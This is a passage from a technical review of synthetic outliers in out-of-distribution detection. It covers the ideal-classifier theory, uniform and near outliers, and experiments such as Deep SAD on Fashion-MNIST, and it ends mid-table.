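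In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller language model to classify texts as toxic, harmless or outlier. The in-distribution data were online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, and the near outliers in the test came from ToxiGen, a collection of subtle hate speech. The model's FPR95 was 12.7%, compared with 83.8% for the best post-hoc score and 4.8% for a detector trained on real ToxiGen texts. The results were much worse when the in-distribution data were a chatbot's answers and the outliers were other categories of harmful answer. FPR95 was 55.8% in one such test and 66.4% in another, and accuracy on the known classes fell from 83.5% to 68.9% in the first.

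Two features of the design make the ToxiGen result look better than it should. Abbas and colleagues generated a separate set of outliers to stand in for each test set, so the detector trained on the kind of novelty it would later meet, an advantage that post-hoc scores lack. Also, a language model generated ToxiGen, while people wrote the ordinary comments, so a detector could do well by recognising machine-written prose, which would be another shortcut. That can't be the whole explanation, because FPR95 was also low, at 10.2%, on film reviews written by people.

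A second application concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. Abbas and colleagues used one that picked the better answer in 98% of chat examples but only 58% of reasoning examples, where guessing would give 50%. They left the model unchanged and trained a single extra layer on its features to recognise maths and code, so that developers could ignore the model's scores on those texts. The layer classified 94.8% of texts correctly when trained with synthetic outliers and 95.2% when trained with real ones. However, telling conversation from computer code is an example of far shift, and the researchers do not compare the layer with a simpler detector.

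### The price of an image

Sampling feature vectors adds almost no training time. In Du and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet-100, ordinary training and VOS each took about 8.2 hours, and NPOS took 8.4. Dream-OOD took nearly 27 hours: 8.2 to learn the text-aligned space, 10.1 to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 to train the classifier. Liao and colleagues measured a lower total for Dream-OOD, about 17 hours, mainly because learning the space took much less time in their runs. They measured about the same total for BOOD. The generated images also take up nearly 12 gigabytes.

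NCIS adds a larger computation before it generates any images. Finding a vector for every CIFAR-100 training image took 13 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, or about 7 seconds of processor time per image. Doorenbos and colleagues found that using a fraction of the images worked almost as well. They also warn that Stable Diffusion may be unable to produce realistic outliers for medical images, where real outliers are also hard to collect. The early-stopped diffusion model avoids this problem because it learns from the normal images, but every new task requires its own generator.

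Most of this extra time is spent before the detector is put into use. SynOOD, for example, adds less than 2 milliseconds per test image to NegLabel. The extra training time doesn't improve detection uniformly, though. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD took about three times as long as NPOS and had a better average FPR95, but it did far worse on textures.

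## The view that a detector learns only its own negatives

Sceptics think that a network learns only to separate normal data from the negatives in its training set, so better synthetic outliers just change which kinds of novelty it catches. Their argument rests on what a two-way classifier computes when training goes perfectly, not on examples such as the noise that Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier memorised.

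### What the ideal classifier computes

Suppose that a share π of the training examples are normal, with density p_in(x), and the rest are synthetic outliers, with density p_out(x). The classifier outputs q(x), its probability that x is normal. Under the usual cross-entropy, the examples at x contribute

−π p_in(x) log q(x) − (1 − π) p_out(x) log(1 − q(x))

to the average loss. A flexible enough network can choose q(x) at each point without regard to the others, so we can minimise this expression point by point. Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

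q(x) = π p_in(x) / [π p_in(x) + (1 − π) p_out(x)] = r(x) / [r(x) + (1 − π)/π],

where r(x) = p_in(x)/p_out(x) is the likelihood ratio. Since q rises whenever r rises, a threshold on q is also a threshold on r. With equal numbers of normal examples and outliers, q crosses one half where the two densities are equal.

No detector can do better against these particular outliers. Flagging a region of input space causes false alarms in proportion to the normal data there, and catches the outliers there. So at any given false-alarm rate, a detector catches the most outliers by flagging the regions with the lowest r first. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that r must then also give the highest AUROC.

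The guarantee holds only if the test outliers also come from p_out. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) derives the same optimum by Bayesian reasoning and adds that p_out is hard to obtain. People who make synthetic outliers choose p_out rather than obtain it, and their choice determines the ideal detector.

Changing the loss doesn't remove this dependence. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out the ideal solution for several methods. For Liu and colleagues' energy training, with margins m_in for normal images and m_out for outliers, it is

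−E(x) = q(x) (m_out − m_in) − m_out,

which ranks inputs exactly as q does. For outlier exposure with K classes, the highest class probability becomes

q(x) [P(x) − 1/K] + 1/K,

where P(x) is the highest class probability the ideal classifier would give if it knew that x was normal. The score now also depends on how easily x fits into a class, which makes it less dependent on the chosen outliers.

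That can also make detection worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a network that classifies one-euro coins by issuing country and is trained with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so P is 1/K for a photograph of that side, and the whole score is 1/K too. A poker chip has q = 0 and gets the same score, so the detector can't tell the two apart, though a plain two-way classifier easily could.

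### One dimension, four sets of outliers

Each normal data point is a number drawn from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The normal data and the outliers have equal weight, and only the outliers change from row to row.

| Training outliers | The ideal detector flags | Normal data flagged | r at x = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1) | x above 1.5 | 6.7% | about 15 million |
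| Uniform from −10 to 10 | x below −2.04 or above 2.04 | 4.2% | about 1/370 |
| Half of each | x below −2.35 or above 1.64 | 6.0% | about 1/190 |

In the first row, log r(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 3)²/2 = 4.5 − 3x, which is zero at x = 1.5. At x = −4 it is 16.5, so the detector gives −4 a probability close to 1 of being normal. That is higher than the probability it gives 0, the centre of the data, where log r is only 4.5. Yet only about one normal point in 32,000 lies below −4. The detector has learned which of two sources an input more probably came from, and −4 is even less likely to come from N(3, 1) than from N(0, 1).

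Uniform outliers correct this. Their density is 1/20 everywhere in the range, and the normal density falls below 1/20 at a distance of 2.04 from zero. Mixing the two sources also catches x = −4, but the uniform half moves the right-hand cutoff from 1.5 to 1.64, so the detector catches 91% of outliers from N(3, 1) instead of 93%.

The fourth set is a thin layer like those VOS and NPOS are designed to build in feature space. Its outliers are spread evenly over the points between 2 and 3 from zero, on both sides. Their density there is 0.5, at least nine times the normal density, so the detector flags the whole band. At x = 6 there are no outliers, and the normal density is about six billionths, so r is formally infinite and the ideal classifier accepts the point. In practice, a training set contains no normal points there either, since the farthest of 10,000 would be about 4 from zero.

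Training therefore gives no information about x = 6, and whether the network flags it depends on how the network extrapolates. Two networks can fit the training data about equally well, yet one will flag x = 6 because its score keeps rising beyond the band, while the other will accept it because its score turns down again at 3.5. Lee and colleagues' claim that the effect of outliers at the boundary spreads outward is thus a claim about how networks extrapolate.

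### Uniform outliers and density level sets

If gaps in the outlier density cause the trouble, the obvious remedy is to leave no gaps. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed precisely what a classifier learns from outliers spread without gaps. The paper uses a reference distribution µ, such as the uniform one, and the density h(x) of normal data relative to µ. A point is an outlier if h(x) is at most some level ρ. The remaining points, where h(x) > ρ, form a density level set.

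To find this set, we can train a classifier to separate normal data from samples of µ, giving the normal data the weight s = 1/(1 + ρ). Its ideal output is

q(x) = s h(x) / [s h(x) + 1 − s],

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that the classification error approaches its minimum if and only if the region on which the classifier and the true level set disagree shrinks to nothing, as measured by µ. Researchers had long used artificial negatives as a rule of thumb, and this result justified the practice. It also let them compare detectors without any real outliers, by measuring classification error on fresh normal data and samples of µ.

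In the one-dimensional example, weighting the normal data and the outliers equally gives ρ = 1 and cutoffs at ±2.04. A user who wants fewer false alarms can give the normal data ten times the weight of the outliers, which lowers ρ to 0.1 and moves the cutoffs to ±2.96.

Drawing outliers from a uniform distribution is still a modeling choice. Steinwart and colleagues stress that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ", and the uniform distribution is less neutral than it looks, because points spread evenly over a measurement are not spread evenly over its logarithm. A change of scale can therefore change which inputs count as outliers.

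The larger problem is that uniform outliers rarely land near the data in high dimensions. In the example, 30% of them lie within 3 of zero, close enough to affect the boundary. With ten independent coordinates of the same kind, only about 6 outliers in a million are within 3 of zero on every coordinate. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR photograph, the share is about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁶, so in practice no outlier will land near the data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that the method finds the right level set given unlimited samples, but quickly becomes ineffective as the dimension grows.

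*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) treats the same emptiness as an advantage, because uniform negatives almost never fall on normal data and so hardly any of their labels are wrong. But the labels are clean because the negatives are far from the normal data, which also means that almost any boundary drawn in the gap will separate the two.

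Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments support this view. They trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. Its AUROC was 100% on noise but averaged 45.9% over seven other sets of outliers, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC was 71% on house numbers, 35% on classroom scenes and 47% on CIFAR-100. They explain that random pixels practically never form anything like a real image, so training left the scores of real images to chance.

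Replacing the noise with nearly nine million web photographs helped a great deal on some test sets, but not all. A two-way classifier trained on these photographs had an AUROC of 99.99% on new photographs from the same collection and 96.4% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the near shift, it had 58.6%, while the confidence of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers gave 89.6%. Training both tasks in one network and combining their scores gave 89.7%, so the web photographs added almost nothing for near shift. One possible reason is that the two CIFAR sets share image statistics that the shrunken web photographs lack. The classifier could then have separated its training sets without learning much about the objects. These results date from 2022, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a detector learns normality in general from a large enough collection of negatives.

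### Adding uniform outliers to known ones

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analysed what uniform outliers contribute when a few real outliers are available. Its example is a detector of sick patients, trained on known cases that all have high blood pressure. A patient with very low blood pressure is rare among healthy people but rarer still among the known cases, so the likelihood ratio is high and the detector accepts the patient as healthy. This patient corresponds to x = −4 in the first row of the table.

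Lau and colleagues therefore add uniform outliers, which makes the outlier density

h₂(x) = s̃ h₋(x) + (1 − s̃),

where h₋ is the density of the known outliers and s̃ is their share of all the outliers. The term 1 − s̃ never falls to zero. With h₁ as the normal density, the likelihood ratio can't exceed h₁(x)/(1 − s̃), so it is low wherever normal data are rare enough.

The added outliers also make the problem easier to learn. With s now the share of normal data in training, the ideal classifier follows the function

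f(x) = [s h₁(x) − (1 − s) h₂(x)] / [s h₁(x) + (1 − s) h₂(x)],

which runs from −1 for a certain outlier to 1 for a certainly normal input. Suppose that the normal data and the known outliers occupy neighbouring regions that touch but don't overlap. Without uniform outliers, f jumps from 1 to −1 at the border. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, and any continuous function must miss f by at least 1 somewhere near the jump. With uniform outliers, f falls gradually as the normal data thin out, and Lau and colleagues prove that it is then as smooth as the densities themselves.

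Their main theorem concerns the error of a suitably sized ReLU network. With high probability, this error exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

[(log n)⁴ / n]^(α(q + 1) / (d + α(q + 2))).

Here n is the smallest of the three sample sizes (normal data, known outliers and uniform outliers), d is the number of dimensions, and α measures the smoothness of f. The exponent q, unrelated to the classifier's output above, is larger when fewer inputs are ambiguous. Under the same assumptions, no method can guarantee a rate that is faster by more than a logarithmic factor. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) had already shown that a ReLU classifier converges to the ideal one when all the outliers are synthetic.

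With α = q = 1, the exponent is 2/(d + 3). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 4 times as much data in one dimension, about 90 times as much in ten, and more than 10¹⁵⁴ times as much in 1,024, the size of the image features in Lau and colleagues' experiments. Real features probably vary in far fewer directions than that, so a network may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but the theorem wouldn't explain why. And because n is the smallest of the three sample sizes, if there are only fifty known outliers, adding more than fifty synthetic ones doesn't tighten the bound.

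A sceptic can accept all of this, because the network converges to the ideal classifier for the mixture h₂, which somebody chose, and the theorem doesn't cover outliers from any other density. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, adding uniform outliers mostly improved detection of unknown kinds of outlier, but it can worsen detection of known kinds, as in the third row of the table. In a test on network traffic, adding 20 synthetic outliers for every real training example lowered the area under the precision–recall curve for the known attack from 0.61 to 0.30 (a perfect detector scores 1).

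### Shirts, sneakers and boots

The density argument explains why training on the wrong outliers may fail to help. It can also make a detector worse, as Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found. They fix the false-alarm rate, usually at 5%, and measure a detector's recall, the share of outliers it flags at that threshold. For two detectors with scores s and s′ and thresholds τ and τ′, the relative scoring bias is

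ξ(s, s′) = recall(s′, τ′) − recall(s, τ).

If s comes from a detector trained only on normal data and s′ from one also trained on outliers, a negative ξ means the outliers made the detector worse.

Ye and colleagues also proved how many validation examples are enough to estimate ξ. To come within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, the number grows as

(1 / (α² ε²)) log(1/δ),

where α is now the share of outliers among the examples. The full bound is very cautious. For an error of 5 points, 95% confidence and 10% outliers, it asks for more than five million examples, while in the researchers' simulations the estimates were already settling down with 10,000 normal ones. A more basic limitation is that the validation outliers must come from the same distribution as the outliers in use. The theorem can help someone discover that a detector has stopped noticing boots, but only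 someone who has pictures of boots.

Boots were one of the test cases. Ye and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with tops as the normal class. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed centre in feature space and scores an image by its distance from that centre. Deep SAD does the same but also pushes known outliers away from the centre. The training set had 6,000 tops and, for Deep SAD, 600 outliers from a single class. The table gives recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over 100 runs. The last column is for a mixture of two classes.

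| Test images | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Deep SAD, shirts | Deep SAD, sneakers | Deep SAD, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
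| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training on shirts made the detector flag pullovers and coats, which it had almost always accepted before, but it also lost most of its ability to flag boots, sneakers and trousers. Training on sneakers did almost no harm, but it didn't help the detector flag anything that resembles a top.

This result is a problem for training on near outliers, since shirts are the outliers close to the training data. Ye and colleagues suggest that near outliers cause large changes in the scoring function, which affect other kinds of outlier unevenly. They saw the same pattern in recordings of radio traffic. Training on a narrowband attack that resembled normal use raised recall on that attack from almost zero to 99%, but lowered recall on two wideband attacks from 99% to 38% and 50%.

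Defenders of synthetic outliers can object that a single class of clothing lies to one side of the data, like N(3, 1), while a good recipe surrounds the data. The last column partly supports this objection. Adding sneakers to the shirts restored detection of boots and preserved the gains on pullovers and coats. But recall on trousers, which don't closely resemble either class, stayed at 5%, compared with 32% for the detector trained without outliers.

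### Where the density argument is silent

The sceptical argument is incomplete because it makes no prediction for points like x = 6. A real network still scores those points, and the scores aren't arbitrary. Ye and colleagues' results suggest this. They also trained autoencoders on the same tops and shirts. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds an image, then flags it if the copy is poor. The shirts lowered the autoencoder's recall on boots from 98% to 90%, while Deep SVDD's recall fell from 92% to 29%. The densities were the same for both methods, so the difference must come from how they extrapolate.

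Smoothness and pretraining might both make networks extrapolate well. If a network's score changes gradually, inputs near a training outlier also get high scores, including inputs outside the region that the outlier density covers. In the features of a network pretrained on millions of pictures, a new breed of dog may differ from the known breeds in much the same way as those breeds differ from one another. The detector could then learn from a few outliers which differences matter.

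In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) provide perhaps the best evidence for this reply. They first draw the sceptic's worry in two dimensions, with all the outliers on one side of the data and a two-way classifier that accepts everything on the other side. Then they show that deep networks trained on photographs often don't behave like that. With each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as the normal class, a plain two-way classifier needed only about 256 random photographs as outliers to beat CSI's AUROC of 91.6%. With the full collection of outliers, it reached 97.7%. These networks started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain the result. The density argument can't explain it either, because 256 points can't surround the normal data in a space with thousands of dimensions.

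Even a single outlier can be enough for a decent result. The best single photographs gave an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. However, Liznerski and colleagues found them by searching for the highest score on the test data, so nobody could have picked them in advance. The worst single photographs gave the two-way classifier an AUROC of 26.3%.

A sceptic would answer that the training and test outliers in these tests were all photographs of everyday things, so they came from the same broad distribution even after the researchers removed the test classes. The network generalised from a few examples of a kind to the rest of that kind, which is useful but is what any good classifier does. The advantage disappeared when the training and test outliers were of different kinds. On MVTec's factory defects, training with random photographs gave an AUROC of about 66% with the two-way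 classifier and 70% with a one-class method, and using more photographs hardly helped. On handwritten digits, the two-way classifier needed a large number of outliers, as one would expect from the drawing.

The evidence on pretraining is stronger, but outliers account for little of the success. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, with no training on the task, to compare each picture with two captions, "a photo of a" followed by the class name and "a photo of something". For single bird species, with all other species as outliers, CLIP's AUROC was 97.1%, compared with 84.1% for the best network they trained from scratch with outliers. Fine-tuning CLIP on outliers raised its AUROC only to 97.5%. CLIP had probably seen many of the "novel" species during pretraining, so this isn't a clean test of detecting unforeseen novelty. On handwritten digits, however, where CLIP's features were poor, its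 AUROC was 59.0%, and training on outliers that were mostly handwritten letters raised it to 96.0%.

A higher average on unfamiliar datasets isn't enough to answer the sceptic. The test outliers must differ in kind from the training outliers, not just be different images. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides its benchmark's outlier datasets into two groups and takes training outliers only from the group it doesn't test on. The experiment must also include the same network, with the same pretraining, trained without outliers, so that the outliers aren't credited for features the network already had.

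Results for each kind of outlier matter too, because an average can hide large losses. When Deep SAD trained with shirts as negatives, its average recall on the eight kinds of clothing it had not seen rose from 38% to 40%, but its recall on boots fell by 63 points. Reporting only the average could make shirts look like slightly helpful negatives.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, a language model proposed 90 kinds of object to paint into driving scenes, and 20 of them turned out to occur in the test sets. When the researchers removed those 20 and trained again, detection got worse. They attribute this to the smaller variety of outliers rather than the loss of the overlapping objects. They may be right, but the view that a detector learns only its own negatives also predicts this drop. Removing 20 other kinds instead, none of them in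 the test sets, would help to separate the two explanations.

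## How close synthetic outliers should lie to the training data

Researchers disagree about whether moving synthetic outliers closer to the training data always helps, and about whether a layer of outliers near the data lets a detector recognize novel inputs far from it.

### Two boxes of outliers

The case for near outliers goes back to a small experiment in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Kimin Lee and colleagues used two Gaussian clusters of points in a plane as the known classes and a square running from −50 to 50 on each axis as the whole input space. They trained a small network to classify points from the two clusters and to assign both classes equal probability for outliers.

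The network was still overconfident near the clusters when its 100 training outliers were scattered over the whole large square. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square, running from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the clusters and undecided everywhere else in the large square. Lee and colleagues infer that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space".

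They also expect that enough outliers from the large square would work about as well. The experiment changed the density of the outliers as well as their distance from the training data. The large square, with an area of 10,000, held one outlier per 100 square units, while the small one held one per 16, so a random point was about 5 units from the nearest outlier in the large square and about 2 in the small one. Matching the small square's density would have taken 625 outliers in the large square.

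No practical number of outliers would fill the space of photographs, so placing them efficiently matters much more there than in a plane. But an experiment in a plane can't show that low confidence also spreads outward in thousands of dimensions. The outliers in the small square were also scattered all around the clusters rather than confined to a thin layer, and the test area extended only 2.5 times as far from the centre as the small square did.

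### The same layer with two different losses

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran almost the same experiment and got the opposite result. They placed two clusters 20 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, and put the training outliers close around them. They tested the network on points from the whole large square. With the loss that Lee and colleagues used, the network was highly confident about many distant points.

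Changing the number of units or input dimensions gave similar results. Units with bounded output reduced the problem. When Vernekar and colleagues drew the training outliers from the whole square instead, the network recognised distant outliers well.

Their explanation builds on Hein and colleagues' theorem that the class outputs of a ReLU network change at fixed rates far from the data. With two classes, confidence stays low only if the outputs change at exactly the same rate. If the rates differ by 0.1 per unit, outputs that start equal are 5 apart after 50 units, and the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%. Training on a layer of synthetic outliers close to the data makes the outputs equal there but does little to make their rates equal farther out.

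Vernekar and colleagues therefore added a third class for outliers, usually called a reject class. The reject output only has to grow faster than the other outputs, not match them, and small errors in the weights don't prevent this. They can't prove that training will find such a solution, but in their experiment it did, and the network rejected the distant points, although the same layer of outliers had failed with a different loss.

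It is less clear how much this matters for photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. Lee and colleagues had also tried a reject class on images and got worse results than with their own loss. Vernekar and colleagues suspect this was because the generated outliers didn't cover the whole boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained on varied web photographs, also got better results by lowering confidence than by adding a class.

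### Covering the whole boundary

Vernekar and colleagues also retested that generator without the head start that the original demonstration gave its classifier. Even after much tuning, the generator produced points close to the clusters but along only part of their boundary. Its loss does not require the points to cover the whole boundary.

Later the same year, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argued in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* that outliers must surround the data in two senses. A picture of a handwritten digit may have 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and thickness, so real digits lie near a low-dimensional curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. An outlier can lie off this surface, or on it but past the point where real digits become rare.

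The researchers trained a variational autoencoder to make both kinds. This network compresses each digit into a vector z of eight numbers, and its decoder g turns z back into an image.

- For outliers off the surface, they compute J = ∂g/∂z. Its eight columns are the directions in which an image can change while staying on the surface. They pick a random direction v of length one at right angles to all eight and form x′ = x + βv, with β drawn between 0.1 and 1.
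- For outliers along the surface, they fit a Gaussian to the vectors z of each class. They then sample from the ellipsoid that encloses 95% of the training data and decode the results into images.

The first kind mostly changes the background and the second mostly changes the digit itself. The distances involved also differ greatly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of β = 1 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by less than 0.04, whereas a misshapen digit can differ from every training image by a whole stroke. No single distance can describe the edge of the data, because a tiny step may be enough to leave the data in one direction, while a much larger step in another still leads to a normal digit.

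With handwritten digits as training data, the new detector accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters as digits, compared with 31.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues. It also rejected every random point on a sphere reaching as far from the origin as the farthest training image, while the older method accepted 21.6%. But the new detector used a reject class as well as new outliers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering the boundary.

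The result on letters is also suspiciously good. Many handwritten O's look exactly like zeros, and if all letters were equally common, O's would make up 3.8% of the test. The detector accepted only 1.6% of letters, so it would have rejected most of the O's. It probably also used differences in how the images in the two datasets were prepared.

### Stopping the image generator later and later

Mirzae and colleagues measured the effect of distance on photographs more directly. They stopped training their diffusion model at different points, so that its images ranged from crude to almost normal, and used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to track how close the images had come. FID summarises the features of the real images by their mean μ and covariance Σ, does the same for the generated images (μ′ and Σ′), and computes

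FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½).

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It is zero when the two sets have the same mean and standard deviation.

The table gives AUROCs from 2022 for detectors trained on one CIFAR-10 class. The first row shows the same pretrained network without fine-tuning on generated images.

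| FID of the generated images | Outliers from the nearest CIFAR-100 class | Outliers from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 65.5% | 91.0% |
| Above 300 | 82.7% | 96.8% |
| 100 to 200 | 87.1% | 97.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.0% | 99.1% |
| Below 20 | 68.2% | 92.6% |

Moving the outliers closer to the training data raised the AUROC until the FID reached 30 to 50. Moving them closer still brought the AUROC almost back to that of the network without fine-tuning. Below an FID of 20, many generated images are probably as normal as the training images. The network must then separate two sets with nearly the same distribution, and an ideal classifier would give every image a probability near one half. The remaining differences are likely to be traces of the generator, and learning to detect these doesn't help the network tell a cat from a tiger.

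The final score is a distance to stored normal images, which kept detection from falling below that starting point. Detectors that use the classifier's output directly lack this protection, as Liao and colleagues found when they trained one using ordinary pictures of the known classes as outliers.

Stopping too late reduced the gain in AUROC much more than stopping too early. Under near shift, the best setting added 24.5 points to the original network's AUROC. The crudest images gave 70% of that gain, and the most realistic ones gave 11%. Mirzae and colleagues describe the method as robust, with at most 2% variation for reasonable FID values. But near-shift AUROC changed by 2.9 points between the two middle sets of generated images, and they give no results for FID values between 20 and 30, where the sharp drop seems to begin.

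The same stopping point was best for both kinds of test outlier, so when the normal class was cats, the closest useful images also worked best for detecting cars and ships. This supports the idea that training on near outliers helps detect more distant ones, though the distance score partly explains the result, since it tends to rise as features move away from the normal ones.

Closeness alone doesn't explain the gains, however. Mirzae and colleagues also compared generators by density, which measures how closely the generated images sit among the real ones, and coverage, the share of real images that have a generated one nearby. On photographs of weather, a GAN scored 0.78 for density and 0.77 for coverage, and the diffusion model scored 0.74 and 0.80, so by these measures both sets of images were about equally close to the data. Yet training on the GAN's images lowered AUROC by 4.1 points,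 while training on the diffusion model's images raised it by 10.5.

### When larger shifts work better

Tack and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern in 2020. To find which alteration of a training image makes the best negative for CSI, their contrastive method, they first trained a network without altered negatives and measured how well it distinguished altered images from ordinary ones. They then trained with each alteration in turn and measured AUROC on real outliers, again with one CIFAR-10 class as normal. Without altered negatives, that AUROC was 87.9%.

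| Alteration | AUROC on altered images, before training on them | AUROC on real outliers, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel filter (keeps mainly the edges) | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 89.2% |
| Blanking out a patch | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 83.8% | 90.7% |
| Rotation | 85.2% | 94.3% |

Rotation and shuffling were the easiest alterations to detect beforehand and also the most useful. The link between ease of detection and usefulness comes mainly from these two. Among the other four, blanking out a patch was the easiest to detect but helped less than noise or blur.

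This conflicts with the diffusion results only if both experiments measure the same kind of distance. FID compares two whole sets of images, while Tack and colleagues measured how often a particular network detected the change. We can put the diffusion images roughly on the second scale, because Mirzae and colleagues also used them as test outliers for existing detectors. PANDA reached an AUROC of 57.7% on them, MSAD 64.9% and Transformaly 75.0%. The comparison is loose because these detectors differ from the network in the CSI experiment, but two of the three figures are below the 69.2% for Sobel-filtered images, the least useful negatives in CSI. By this measure, very close outliers worked well in the diffusion method but hardly at all in CSI.

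A likely reason is that an alteration can be hard to detect before training but easy to learn. A network that has never been trained to reject Sobel-filtered images may fail to detect them, but once it trains on them, it can identify them by their missing colour alone, without learning much about the object. Rotating an image doesn't add such a simple cue. The poor results of CutPaste's plain grey rectangles also fit this explanation.

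How far an alteration moves an image from the training data also depends on the data. On textures, using rotated images as outliers made detection worse, while using images with added Gaussian noise improved it. Rotation fails there because a rotated texture is still normal, much like the output of a diffusion model trained for too long.

Tack and colleagues don't recommend the largest possible shift either. They look for images that are "'nearby' but 'not-too-nearby'" and that still have meaning, unlike pure noise, which would be easy to detect. Both experiments are consistent with outliers becoming more useful as they move away from the training data, then less useful once they are obvious. Neither experiment measured the full range of distances on one scale, so they don't show which distance is best.

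### Setting the distance without real outliers

Methods that sample in feature space have settings that directly control how far outliers lie from the training data. In GCOS, the 95th and 99th percentiles bound the shell, and Karzanov and Detyniecki describe these values as a default that needs no tuning for each dataset. They kept the percentiles fixed and varied the share of variance that determines which directions are available for outliers.

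A share of 90%, the lowest value plotted, worked best, so a lower share might work better still. Results got worse as the share approached 100%, which leaves few directions to choose from. Averaging more directions to produce each outlier also helped, while the number of outliers per class had no clear effect. Small differences between settings would be hard to see, because AUROC over five runs of the method had a standard deviation of 2.1 points on dog breeds and 3.0 points on coloured digits.

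Li and Zhang avoid choosing a single distance because HamOS collects outliers all along its path. The path starts midway between two classes, and they tested how much this matters by adding Gaussian noise to the starting point. Average FPR95 rose from 10.5% to at most 12.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.7% to 48.1% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that starting midway between classes is essential.

The size of the noise suggests otherwise. The feature vectors have 128 coordinates and length one. At the strongest level tested, a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate, the noise has a typical length of about 2.3. Adding it and rescaling to length one turns the starting point by about 66 degrees. On CIFAR-10, class centres are on average 86 degrees apart, so a midpoint is only about 43 degrees from each of its two centres. Moving the starting point farther than that raised FPR95 by less than 2 points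 on either dataset.

How HamOS moves away from its starting point mattered more. When Li and Zhang replaced its long, guided jumps with a random walk, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 18.9%, worse than the 16.3% for CIDER, which uses no outliers. They attribute the benefit of HamOS to the variety of its outliers, and a random walk probably leaves them bunched together. Covering a range of distances may therefore be safer than looking for the best one. Vernekar and colleagues also used a range, drawing β between 0.1 and 1, though they set those limits by hand.

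NPOS was more sensitive than HamOS to how it samples outliers, and its results depended heavily on the number of random candidates it draws. Because NPOS keeps the most distant candidates, that number also affects how far the outliers lie from the training data.

Without real outliers, the designer of the detector has to choose the distance from normal data alone or from experience with other datasets. The percentiles in GCOS need only normal images. They set the share of normal images beyond the inner edge of the shell, about 5%, but don't show where real novelty will appear. The FID rule of Mirzae and colleagues can also be applied without outliers. But its value is five times as large for large images as for small ones, so FID isn't a fixed unit of distance, and a hospital with a new type of scan would have to guess which value to use.

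The CSI procedure is the closest to a measurement that a user could repeat. It requires only normal images and a list of alterations, though someone still has to judge which altered images are meaningful. All these researchers could check their choices against test outliers, which a user may not have.

A user can test for the worst mistake in the diffusion experiment by checking whether a new classifier can separate held-out normal images from fresh synthetic ones. If it can't, the outliers are too close to be of much use in training. If it separates them almost perfectly after a few training steps, the outliers are probably too easy. Between these extremes, the test doesn't show which distance is best, because the best distance depends on the novelty the detector will encounter.

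## Whether gains carry over to other kinds of novelty

Experiments that train a detector on one kind of outlier and test it on another have had mixed results. Some detectors got better at detecting novelty that looked nothing like their training outliers, while others did worse than they would have without outlier training.

### Narrow and varied training outliers

The clearest failure to carry over, and one of the oldest, comes from an experiment with real outliers in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, which also tests a generator. Lee and colleagues trained one classifier on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and another on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers. They tested each on the kind of outlier it had trained with and on three other kinds. The table gives AUROC.

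| Normal data | Training outliers | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Training with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 99.9% |
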